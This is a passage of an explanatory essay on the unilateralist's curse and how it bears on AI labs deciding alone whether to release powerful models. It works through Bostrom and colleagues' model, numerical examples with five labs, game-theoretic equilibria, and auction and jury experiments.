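# The unilateralist's curse and lone actors in decisions about advanced AI

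## What the unilateralist's curse is and why it matters for AI

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any one of its well-meaning members can take that step alone. Three Oxford researchers, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named the problem. It can arise when several people, companies or governments can each take the same action, disagree about whether it is wise, and cannot stop one another. One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia.

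In 1859 Thomas Austin, an English settler with an estate at Barwon Park in Victoria, asked his family in England to send him rabbits to hunt. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) traces what followed. A ship carrying 24 rabbits reached Melbourne on Christmas Day. Within three years there were thousands, and in 1865 Austin told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his own land. Their descendants spread by about 100 km a year and within 50 years occupied an area 13 times as large as their native range in Spain and Portugal. Nobody has managed to reverse this. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*, Western Australia built a 3,256 km fence, but rabbits had entered the state before it was finished, and they now cost the Australian economy more than $200 million a year.

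In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) repeat a remark traditionally attributed to Austin, that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They point out that many other people could have introduced rabbits, and that it took only one landowner who thought it was a good idea.

Settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, and the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* counts at least 90 further importations before 1859, none of which led to an invasion. McLennan (2015), in *Australia's Rabbits*, mentions that another landowner, Thomas Holt, also imported rabbits for sport. The earlier animals were mostly tame breeds, whereas Austin's had wild ancestry. Alves and colleagues found that 57 of the 62 mainland rabbits they sequenced belonged to a single genetic group, which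 they trace to his consignment. Many of Austin's neighbours had done something similar without harm, so he was not going ahead with an idea that they had considered and rejected. The case is therefore better evidence of how large an effect one person can have than of how a group disagrees. It also shows that a record of harmless steps may reveal little about the next one, if that step differs in a way nobody has thought to check.

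A lab that decides alone to release a dangerous AI model is in much the same position as Austin. It needs nobody's agreement, and the consequences fall on people who had no say. If it releases open weights (published model parameters that anyone can copy and run), it cannot recall them.

AI labs already face decisions of this kind. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not release the model to the public because of its skill at cyberattack. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that the company instead gave access to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers reached equivalent capabilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, nine weeks later, with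 safeguards around the riskiest functions. One company made both decisions, and if it was right that other developers would catch up, each of them would eventually face the same choice and might judge it differently.

### The terms

In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can take or block a step whatever the others think. A lone actor is a lab, government or person that takes or blocks such a step without the other members' agreement. Even a superpower can be a lone actor.

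The definition should include blocking because some steps need everyone's cooperation. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse and call it spoiling. When one refusal is enough to stop a good step, the most pessimistic member of the group decides the outcome instead of the most optimistic.

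A branch point is a decision after which the future of AI takes one of several very different courses that are hard to reverse. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the curse also occurs when a group can undo a mistake, but in a milder form, in which people waste resources on repairs or the two sides spend their effort undoing each other's work. At a branch point, the group has no chance to repair the mistake. Withholding a model is usually easier to revisit, as Anthropic's release in June showed, while publishing its weights is close to final.

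### Where the idea comes from

The idea first circulated at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong (2012), a colleague there, wrote the technical report *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* as an addendum to the paper, so a draft must have existed by then. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) already tell the rabbit story in the working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, and the journal *Social Epistemology* published the final version online on 26 January 2016. The "principle of conformity" in the title is the remedy they propose, which is that actors in a unilateralist situation should become less ready to act alone.

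Both versions open with invented cases. In one, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The 2016 version adds a real case. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission releases more neutrons than it takes to trigger it, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, fearing a German bomb, and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. This case fits the theory better than Austin's because Rotblat, unlike Austin, was trying to serve the public interest, and other physicists who had made the same observation had probably kept silent on purpose.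 Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his disclosure did harm on balance.

### The winner's curse

The name comes from auction theory. Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill on one piece of land, and the oil under it is worth the same to whichever company gets it. Each company's geologists estimate how much oil there is, and the average estimate may be about right. But the company with the highest estimate tends to make the highest bid, so the winner is likely to be the company that overestimated most, and it pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971 after noticing that the sites they won usually held less oil than they expected. Thaler and Imas (2025)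 explain in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that the company tended to win the sites about which its own geologists had been unusually hopeful, rather than a random sample of those it had bid for.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students in Boston, selling jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students underestimated the jars' value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

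The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the winner's curse, but bidders in an auction seek their own gain, while each actor in the unilateralist's curse wants to take the step only if it would leave the world better off. The curse therefore doesn't require greed, and it doesn't require biased judgement either, since errors that are as likely to be too low as too high are enough to produce it. An overconfident bidder loses its own money and has some reason to bid lower next time. When a lone actor misjudges a step with worldwide effects, most of the loss falls on others, including those who considered the same step and declined to take it.

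The curse differs from the more familiar worry that AI labs race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative version, three racing labs pass through takeoff (a period of very rapid AI progress) in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Labs that cared about everyone's safety as much as their own would have little reason to race in this way. They could still disagree about whether a particular model was safe to release, and the most confident lab would release it. Real labs presumably face both problems at once, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a given release came from ambition or honest error.

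### Why AI is a likely place for it

Most unilateralist situations do little damage, because institutions catch the mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer, and sees a warning of possible side effects, should pass the molecule on anyway, because the later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers. Similarly, most new ventures in a market fail, but society still gains from the founders who ignored the majority and tried.

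Armstrong expects trouble where no such later stage exists. He names three conditions: a small chance of an extreme disaster, weak regulation, and a new technology. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would meet all three. The first condition raises the stakes and also worsens disagreement, because there is little data about very rare disasters, and actors who rely on different theoretical models will reach very different estimates.

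Governments have since begun to add later stages. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI said in June that it would let the government review its models before release under a voluntary executive order, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed in September, audits safety but, Gan notes, sets no limit on speed. These measures weaken Armstrong's second condition without removing it. A voluntary review is also a poor defence against this problem, since the lab most convinced that its model is harmless has the least reason to wait for one. In spring 2026 the press was still discussing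 who should govern access to the most capable models, as CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) records.

### What a lone actor can do

A lone actor can take a step that affects everyone, for example by publishing the weights of a model that helps people build weapons. It can stop its own work, although Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. It can also try to stop everyone else's work. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes how the US government did this on a small scale in June 2026, causing two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days.

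The curse applies differently to releasing a system, stopping one's own work, and stopping everyone else's. One lab can decide for all of them by releasing a system, but a lab that stops its own work decides only for itself, unless the others cannot continue without it. Stopping everyone else has worldwide effects, even though it looks cautious, and if several actors have the power to do it, the one that thinks most highly of the idea will act first.

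### Five labs and one model

Suppose five labs, A to E, can each release the same model, which would speed up medical research but also help people who want to attack computer networks. None of the labs knows the net value to the world of releasing it. Each makes its own estimate, and each wants to release the model only if the true value is positive. If even one lab releases the model, everyone will have access to it.

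The example simplifies by assuming that the labs have no commercial interest in the outcome and that the value of the release does not depend on which lab makes it. The second assumption excludes a lab that believes, perhaps correctly, that its own safeguards are better than the rest. The example also assumes that the errors in the five estimates are independent. In practice, labs read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes will partly coincide, and five labs may provide fewer than five independent estimates.

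Now suppose that the release would do harm, with a true value of −1 on a scale where 1 is the typical size of an error. In this invented example, Lab A estimates −2.1, Lab B −1.4, Lab C −0.9, Lab D −0.6 and Lab E +0.3. The average is −0.94, very close to the true value. If the labs are naive actors, meaning that each acts whenever its own estimate is positive and does not consider what the others' inaction implies, Lab E releases the model. Lab E's estimate is too high by 1.3. Lab A's is too low by 1.1, but that error does not affect the outcome, because Lab A's refusal does not stop Lab E from releasing the model.

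## Why the most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom and colleagues use a short mathematical model to work out how often someone would take a harmful step, such as a release. The step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does harm. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the actors' errors are independent of one another.

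### From one lab's error to the group's

For the five labs with V = −1, suppose again that each lab makes an error in estimating the value, and that these errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. A lab will release the model only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, because any smaller error leaves its estimate below zero. The chance of this, p, is 16%. In general, p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. Here F(1) is 84%.

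The model stays unreleased only if every lab refuses to release it. Each lab refuses with probability 1 − p, or 84%. Since the errors are independent, the chance that two labs both refuse is 0.84 × 0.84, or 71%, and the chance that N labs all refuse is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one lab releases the model is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 29% with two labs, 58% with five, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

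Each lab in the group of twenty makes the mistake 16% of the time, the same as a lab on its own, but the group has twenty chances to make it. Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk of at least one actor making the mistake passes 50% with four actors. Their formula gives 49.9% for four, so passing 50% takes five, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

The result doesn't depend on the bell curve either, because the last step of the calculation uses only p. The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organisations that campaign for AI systems which may deserve moral consideration. Each organisation judges a tricky proposal correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten judge a harmful proposal correctly is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so at least one of these quite reliable organisations will probably misjudge it.

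*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2021) surveys mathematical results that support the idea that large groups judge well under suitable conditions. In the model, the average of the labs' estimates does become more accurate as the group grows. Its typical error falls from about 0.45 with five labs to 0.22 with twenty. But the lab with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate gets worse as the group grows. On average, it is 1.16 above the true value with five labs and 1.87 above it with twenty.

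### Which harmful steps get through

The chance of a release also depends on how harmful it would be. The table shows the formula's results for a mildly harmful release (V = −0.5), the original example, and a release that does twice as much harm.

| True value | 1 lab | 2 labs | 5 labs | 10 labs | 20 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
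| −2 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 21% | 37% |

Labs are less likely to take clearly bad steps, because only a very large error can make them look good. When V = −1, a release becomes more likely than not once there are five labs. When V = −2 it takes 31 labs, and when V = −3 it takes 514.

The expected loss is the chance of a release multiplied by the harm it would do. With five labs, this is 0.42 at V = −0.5, 0.58 at V = −1 and 0.22 at V = −2. The expected loss for five naive labs is therefore greatest when the harm is about the size of their typical error. A slightly harmful step often gets through but does little harm, and a very harmful one usually gets no support. With twenty labs, the expected loss is greatest at about V = −1.4, so a larger group takes harmful steps more often, and the steps with the greatest expected loss are more harmful.

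Catastrophic releases are safe from the curse only if people can easily see that they would be catastrophic. The scale measures harm in units of the typical error, so the chance of release depends on how large the harm is compared with the labs' uncertainty about it. If the typical error doubles to 2, five labs will release a model with V = −2 in 58% of cases, the same rate as with half the harm and half the error. Armstrong expects this sort of wide disagreement about rare disasters, where he writes that "the curse bites harder".

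The risk also depends on how large errors can get. In a note to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of a mistaken step approaches 100% as actors are added, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is worse than that limit. For instance, if no lab could overestimate a release by more than 1.5, no number of labs would release a model with V = −2. The bell curve has no such limit but makes huge errors extremely rare, and they may be more common in real judgement. With many actors, a small difference in how often large errors occur can greatly change the risk. If each lab's chance of misjudging a release with V = −2 were 5% instead of 2.3%, the chance that at least one of twenty labs would release the model would be 64% instead of 37%.

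### How many actors there are

Since so much depends on N, it matters who counts as an actor. Armstrong gives the example of spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. He thinks most cities could afford this, so if each could decide alone, one would almost certainly start. But he also thinks a city would be very unlikely to start over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries have grown used to negotiating such matters. N should therefore include only actors that could really go ahead, which may be far fewer than those with the money and equipment.

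It is also easy to count too few actors. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it, arguing that the benefit of undermining nuclear secrecy outweighed the harm of helping other countries to build the bomb. A count of only the four governments would have left out the magazine.

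In AI, several developers can reach similar capabilities at about the same time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, performed comparably. Even if OpenAI had kept its weights private, it could not have decided alone whether models with similar capabilities would be openly available.

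### Why honest errors are enough

The 58% arises without any commercial motive, although such motives can make a real lab more eager to release. Bostrom and colleagues point out in another note that a self-interested actor can harm the common good either because its interests conflict with everyone else's or because it misjudges its own interests. The unilateralist's curse can occur even when neither of these is true.

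The curse can arise even if labs aren't optimistic on average, though optimism would make it worse. If every lab overrated the release by 0.5 on average, a single lab would go ahead 31% of the time, and at least one of five labs would do so 84% of the time. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that one likely source of such optimism is people's tendency to favour their own ideas.

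Extra caution in every lab would reduce the risk, but a fixed amount stops being enough as more labs gain the ability to act. If each lab underrated the release by 0.5 on average, the risk with five labs would fall from 58% to 29%, but with twenty equally cautious labs it would be 75%. Actors who want to correct for the effect therefore need some idea of how many others there are.

### Steps that cannot be undone

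Being able to reverse a step reduces the harm from a mistake, but not the chance that somebody takes the step. If the labs could withdraw the model quickly enough to prevent nine tenths of the harm, the expected loss with five labs would fall from 0.58 to about 0.06. This works only if somebody notices the harm in time, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that when a step's bad effects are not obvious, they may occur before anyone sees the problem. Even early detection may not help much with open weights, because a lab cannot recall them.

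Labs can revisit a refusal but not an irreversible approval, so the risk of a mistaken approval can also grow with repeated reviews, even if no lab becomes less careful. Suppose the five labs each review the question once a year for four years, with an independent chance of error each time. That gives twenty chances for a mistake, and the risk rises from 58% to 97%. The true figure would be lower, because a lab's later judgments will resemble its earlier ones and labs should learn something between reviews.

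### When one refusal is enough

The examples so far assume that the step is harmful. If it would do good, the freedom to act alone works well. With V = +1, a single lab would wrongly hold the model back 16% of the time. With five labs, the benefit would be lost only if all five made that mistake, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

If the good step instead needs the agreement of all five labs, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is 58%. This is the earlier calculation with every sign reversed, so Bostrom and colleagues treat taking an action and blocking it as formally equivalent. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies this to censorship. A review board member who can censor a post that all the other reviewers consider harmless is a lone actor, just like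 someone who publishes a dangerous post against everyone else's judgement.

Three decades earlier, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied the same trade-off in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. They compared two ways for two fallible reviewers to screen projects: a polyarchy, in which either reviewer can approve a project, and a hierarchy, in which both must approve it. If each reviewer accepts 84% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, as the labs in the model would at V = +1 and V = −1, the polyarchy accepts 97% of good projects and 29% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 71% and 3%.

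Sah and Stiglitz show that whether one reviewer's approval should be enough depends on the projects the reviewers disagree about. The group should require both approvals only if those projects do more harm than good on average. Letting anyone act is therefore a sensible rule for much of ordinary life, where most new ideas are harmless or easy to abandon. It becomes a curse when some of the disputed projects would do far more harm than the rest would do good.

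The United Nations Security Council veto is a practical example of blocking. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block action. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), this led to gridlock, and when governments founded the UN in 1945 they gave the veto to only five countries. The model implies that having fewer possible blockers is better, but five can still stop a lot. By the end of 2025, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments.

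*Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes a recent case. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have supported Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and ended the UN peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. A Russian draft that would have extended the mission to the end of October 2027 then failed for lack of votes. The mission's mandate was due to expire the next day, months earlier than either draft had proposed.

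It is unclear how many vetoes are honest mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some reflect national interests, but note that governments often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good. The United States, for example, argued in 2011 that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would hinder peace talks. But if vetoes came mainly from random errors of similar size, the five members would have cast roughly equal numbers, whereas the Soviet Union and Russia account for 155 and France for 18. Security Council Report also finds clear patterns in what countries block. Of the 96 vetoes the Soviet Union cast during the Cold War, 37 were against applications for UN membership, and the United States has most often used its veto to protect Israel. The Council illustrates well how much power a single refusal can have, but it is weaker evidence that well-meaning actors misjudge the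 common good in the way the model describes.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

The figures assume that the actors share the same aims, that the step has the same value whoever takes it, that the actors' errors are independent, and that one actor is enough to take the step. Real AI labs are unlikely to meet all four assumptions exactly.

Differences in aims change the kind of problem more than its size. A lab whose aims differ from the others' may release a model even though it has estimated the harm correctly. Seeing the other labs' estimates would not change its mind, whereas a well-meaning lab should be glad to learn that it has made a mistake.

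The value of a step often depends on who takes it. If the lab that releases the model has better safeguards than the rest, the simple calculation overstates the risk. But the calculation may also understate it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that an actor with poor judgement is more likely both to take a harmful step and to carry it out badly. Suppose one of the five labs makes errors twice as large as the others do. Its chance of releasing the harmful model is 31%, compared with 16% for each of the others, so the lab most likely to release the model is also the one least suited to handle it. The risk for the whole group rises from 58% to 65%.

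Some steps need more than one actor. The same essay considers a campaign that any two organisations could start together but none could start alone, and concludes that a milder version of the curse remains. If a release needed two of the five labs, and any two that favoured it would go ahead, the risk would fall from 58% to 18%. With twenty labs and the same requirement, it would be 85%. Requiring a partner protects well only in a small group, because in a large one a mistaken lab can probably find another that has made the same mistake.

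Independence is the assumption that real labs most obviously break. The risk with five labs is 58% when they judge independently and 16% when they all share a single judgement, because they then behave like one lab. If each case holds half the time, the risk averages 37%. If half of the variance in every lab's error instead comes from a common source, the risk is about 41%. Both figures are well below 58%, but more than twice the risk with a single lab. With twenty labs, sharing a judgement half the time lowers the risk from 97% to 56%.

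So shared errors weaken the curse, but they make it more likely that all the labs are wrong together. When the five labs judge independently, the chance that all of them mistake the harmful model for a good one is about one in 10,000. In the mixture, it is 8%. In a reply to a comment on the LessWrong post, its author calls bias across a whole community "a different, and harder, problem". If all five labs rely on the same safety test and it misses a dangerous ability, a lab that asks the other four will hear that the model is safe.

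## What careful actors would do, and what people do

Lab E released the harmful model because it relied only on its own estimate, which was +0.3. It could have avoided the mistake without contacting any other lab by using a correction that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Before acting, a lab asks what the step would be worth if nobody else were willing to take it.

### The decisive case

Lab E's choice affects the outcome only if the other four labs all refuse to release the model. In that case, all four have presumably estimated that the release has negative value, which is strong evidence that Lab E has missed something. Lab E can work this out beforehand, without seeing the refusals.

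The size of the correction depends on what the labs believed before they examined the model. Suppose, as Bostrom and colleagues do in their worked example, that the values of such steps follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors vary by the same amount. A lab should halve its measurement, so Lab E would expect the release to be worth +0.15 if it were deciding alone. To allow for the decisive case, it multiplies the weight it gives each possible value V by F(−V)^4, the chance that four naive labs would all refuse a release of that value. They would all refuse half the time if the release were worth −1, but only about once in 1,600 times if it were worth +1. After this adjustment, Lab E expects the release to be worth −0.73 and keeps the model private.

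Careful bidders in an auction make the same correction, which economists call bid shading. They bid what they would expect the object to be worth if they learned they had won, which is less than their first estimate. An actor that can block a step should make the opposite correction. A government about to veto a resolution should ask what the resolution would be worth if every other member supported it, because its veto matters only in that case.

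### How cautious to be

The figure of −0.73 assumes that the other four labs are naive. If they are careful too, they will sometimes refuse good releases, so their refusals become weaker evidence that a release is bad. The labs therefore need a rule that works when all of them follow it.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule where an actor takes the step only if its estimate is above a fixed threshold. They calculate that the threshold with the best average result for the group is zero for a single actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. So in a group of four, a lab should hold back unless its estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error.

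With five labs and a threshold of 1.13, the chance that at least one lab releases a model with V = −1 falls from 58% to 8%. But the group also misses more good steps. If V = +1, all five labs refuse in 5% of cases, compared with about 0.01% when they are naive.

These thresholds depend on strong assumptions. The labs must know how many of them there are, how widely values and errors vary, and that their errors are independent. Each lab must also know that the others are using the same threshold, which matters a lot. If the other four labs stay naive, the best threshold for one careful lab is about 3.3. At least one naive lab would approve almost any good release, so a refusal by all four is strong evidence that the release is bad. The careful lab would therefore almost never act alone. Its restraint would also achieve little, since at least one of the naive labs would still release a model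 with V = −1 half of the time.

### Why always refusing is not the answer

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, explains why a lab that responds to the curse by never acting alone is too cautious. The post applies mathematics from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studied a similar problem in a model of juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote.

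In the post's basic model, a step is equally likely to be good or bad. Each actor receives a private signal that is correct with probability p, such as the result of its own safety review. The actors all want the same outcome, and they regard taking a bad step and missing a good one as equally serious mistakes. Each chooses without knowing the others' choices. The post looks for an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no actor could improve the expected result by changing only its own strategy.

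Suppose first that five labs have signals that are 75% accurate and that each lab acts on its own signal. If Lab E gets a good signal, its choice decides the outcome only if the other four labs got bad ones. The signals are equally reliable, so Lab E's good signal cancels one bad signal and leaves three. Each of these triples the odds against the release being good, which makes them 27 to 1, so the chance that it is good is only 3.6%. For N labs with signals of accuracy p, this chance is 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^(N − 2)), and with 15 labs at 75% accuracy it is less than one in a million. Lab E should refuse to release, so with three or more labs, it is not an equilibrium for each lab to act on its own signal.

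This step of the argument assumes that the other labs, unlike Austin's neighbours, have considered the release and decided against it. If each of the other four labs had only a 50% chance of having considered it, the chance that the release is good would be 44% instead of 3.6%, and Lab E should still hold back, but only just.

Now suppose every lab follows this reasoning and always refuses. Lab E then learns nothing from the other labs' refusals, because they would have refused whatever their signals were. Its only evidence is its own signal, which is right 75% of the time, so it should release the model. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium either.

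The solution is for a lab to refuse after a bad signal, and after a good one to act only with some probability, r. The right r makes the decisive case an even bet. If r were higher, the others' refusals would be stronger evidence and each lab would prefer to hold back. If it were lower, each lab would prefer to act. The condition is:

(p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − pr)/(1 − (1 − p)r))^(N − 1) = 1

The first factor is the evidence from the lab's own good signal. In the second factor, 1 − pr is the chance that another lab refuses a good release, and 1 − (1 − p)r is the chance that it refuses a bad one. For 15 labs with signals that are 75% accurate, r is about 15%.

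A responsible lab in this model needs to randomize its decision about a dangerous release only because each signal is either good or bad, which puts all the labs with good signals in the same position. When estimates vary in strength, as they do in Bostrom and colleagues' model, a threshold can replace the randomness by leaving the decision to labs with unusually strong evidence.

The table compares careful labs, which follow the equilibrium, with naive labs, which always act on a good signal. All the signals are 75% accurate.

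| Number of labs | Careful labs: chance of acting on a good signal | Careful labs: harmful step taken | Careful labs: good step missed | Naive labs: harmful step taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 76% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 42% | 19% | close to 100% |

If a step is bad, a large group of naive labs will almost certainly take it. Careful labs are less likely to, because each becomes less willing to act as others join, but their risk levels off at 42% instead of falling to zero. This limit is 1 − ((1 − p)/p)^((1 − p)/(2p − 1)). Their chance of missing a good step approaches ((1 − p)/p)^(p/(2p − 1)), or 19%.

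If good and bad steps are equally common, 15 careful labs are wrong about 30% of the time, while one lab deciding alone is wrong 25% of the time. The group does worse even though it has 15 signals, because the labs have no way to combine them. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

In one of the game's other equilibria, a single lab follows its own signal and the rest always refuse, which brings the error rate back to 25%. But the labs would need some way to know which of them decides.

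The limits also depend on how accurate the signals are. With 60% accuracy, a very large group of careful labs takes a harmful step 56% of the time and misses a good one 30% of the time. With 90% accuracy, the figures are 24% and 8%. The limits also depend on how bad the labs consider each mistake. If they consider a harmful release twice as bad as a missed good one, and their signals are 75% accurate, the risk of a harmful release falls to 18%, but they miss 54% of good ones. If they consider it at least three times as bad, no lab should act on such a signal, and the group misses every good release.

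### Whether only irrational actors are cursed

The LessWrong post argues that informal discussions of the curse often fail to mention that it depends on the actors being irrational. A rational actor would consider the case in which its choice is decisive, so a harmful step need not become inevitable as more rational actors gain the ability to take it.

This is correct but limited, and the post acknowledges that Bostrom and colleagues knew most of it. Their main result is explicitly about agents who act on their own judgement, and they write that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse without communication. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because people only roughly resemble ideal reasoners and the value of a real decision is seldom a single number that someone can adjust with a formula.

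The post's author also thinks the 2016 paper's statement that the curse "is lifted" may be too generous to rational actors. But that statement is about a different situation. It follows a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, who showed that rational agents with the same starting beliefs cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge among them. The labs in the equilibrium above don't know each other's conclusions, so they can still disagree.

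The curse therefore affects rational actors too. Five careful labs still take a harmful step 43% of the time, compared with 25% for one lab alone, because they cannot share what they know. Naivety explains why the risk climbs towards certainty as the group grows. Calling the naive actors irrational may suggest that they are foolish, when they could be excellent judges of the model itself. They overlook one piece of evidence, which is easy to do because nobody has presented it to them.

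Real actors can often talk to one another, which changes the jury model's results. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), Coughlan added communication and mistrials to the model. He found general conditions under which jurors can do no better than to vote according to their own signals, and unanimity then performs better than any other voting rule. Mistrials also matter when actors don't communicate. If a split jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, a single juror no longer settles the case. The equivalent for AI would be an arrangement in which one lab's wish to release a model led to further review instead of a release.

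### Experiments with bidders and jurors

Economists have long tested whether people reason about the decisive case. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with results from bidding experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. In these experiments, a buyer bid for an object, and the seller, who knew its value, accepted only if the bid was high enough. A careful buyer would therefore treat acceptance as a sign that the object might be worth less than expected.

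Holt and Sherman used three versions of the game. In the first, buyers who overlook what acceptance implies about an object's value offer too much. In the second, they offer too little, because they don't realise that a higher offer would also win more valuable objects. In the third, overlooking it makes no difference.

| Version | Average offer | Offer by a careful buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking the seller's information leads to high offers | 3.78 | about 3.00 |
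| Overlooking it leads to low offers | 0.74 | about 1.00 |
| Overlooking it makes no difference | 2.03 | about 2.00 |

Buyers were almost exactly right in the third version and off by about a quarter in the other two, too high in one and too low in the other. General optimism or a love of winning would have raised all three averages. The pattern suggests that people can handle the arithmetic of bidding but neglect what another party's choice implies about the facts. A naive actor makes the same mistake.

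Companies that bid regularly seem to do better. The LessWrong post cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which looked for the winner's curse in US federal auctions and found that firms bid in an impressively rational way. This should be only mildly reassuring about AI labs. Like those firms, they have expert staff, but they get little practice at judging releases with a small chance of disaster.

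Jurors are in a position closer to that of the labs. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one lab can release the model. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote guilty, which suggests that they have seen evidence of guilt. A careful juror who thinks the defendant is probably innocent should take this into account. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people do this, using juries of three and six. They compared unanimity with majority rule, and juries that deliberated with juries that did not.

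When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even though their private information pointed towards innocence. This is roughly what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts, and it shows that many people can adjust for the case in which their vote is decisive, whether by explicit reasoning or by instinct.

The theory did less well at predicting verdicts. It implied that unanimous juries would convict more innocent defendants than majority juries, but in the experiments they convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which jurors follow the theory but sometimes make mistakes. Unanimous juries probably convicted fewer innocent defendants because one mistaken vote for acquittal is enough to block a conviction.

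In a jury, that sort of accident protects the innocent, but among AI labs it would make harm more likely, because one lab's lapse is enough to release a model. If each of 15 careful labs independently had a 5% chance of forgetting the correction and releasing a harmful model, there would be a 54% chance that at least one did.

### Experiments on the curse itself

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the curse directly in *It Only Takes One*. Their main example is the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. One team synthesised its genome and published the work, although other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone build a weapon. The working paper reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, or lawyers and judges, and others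 were economic games with members of the public. In the cases they examined, everyone who could impose an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

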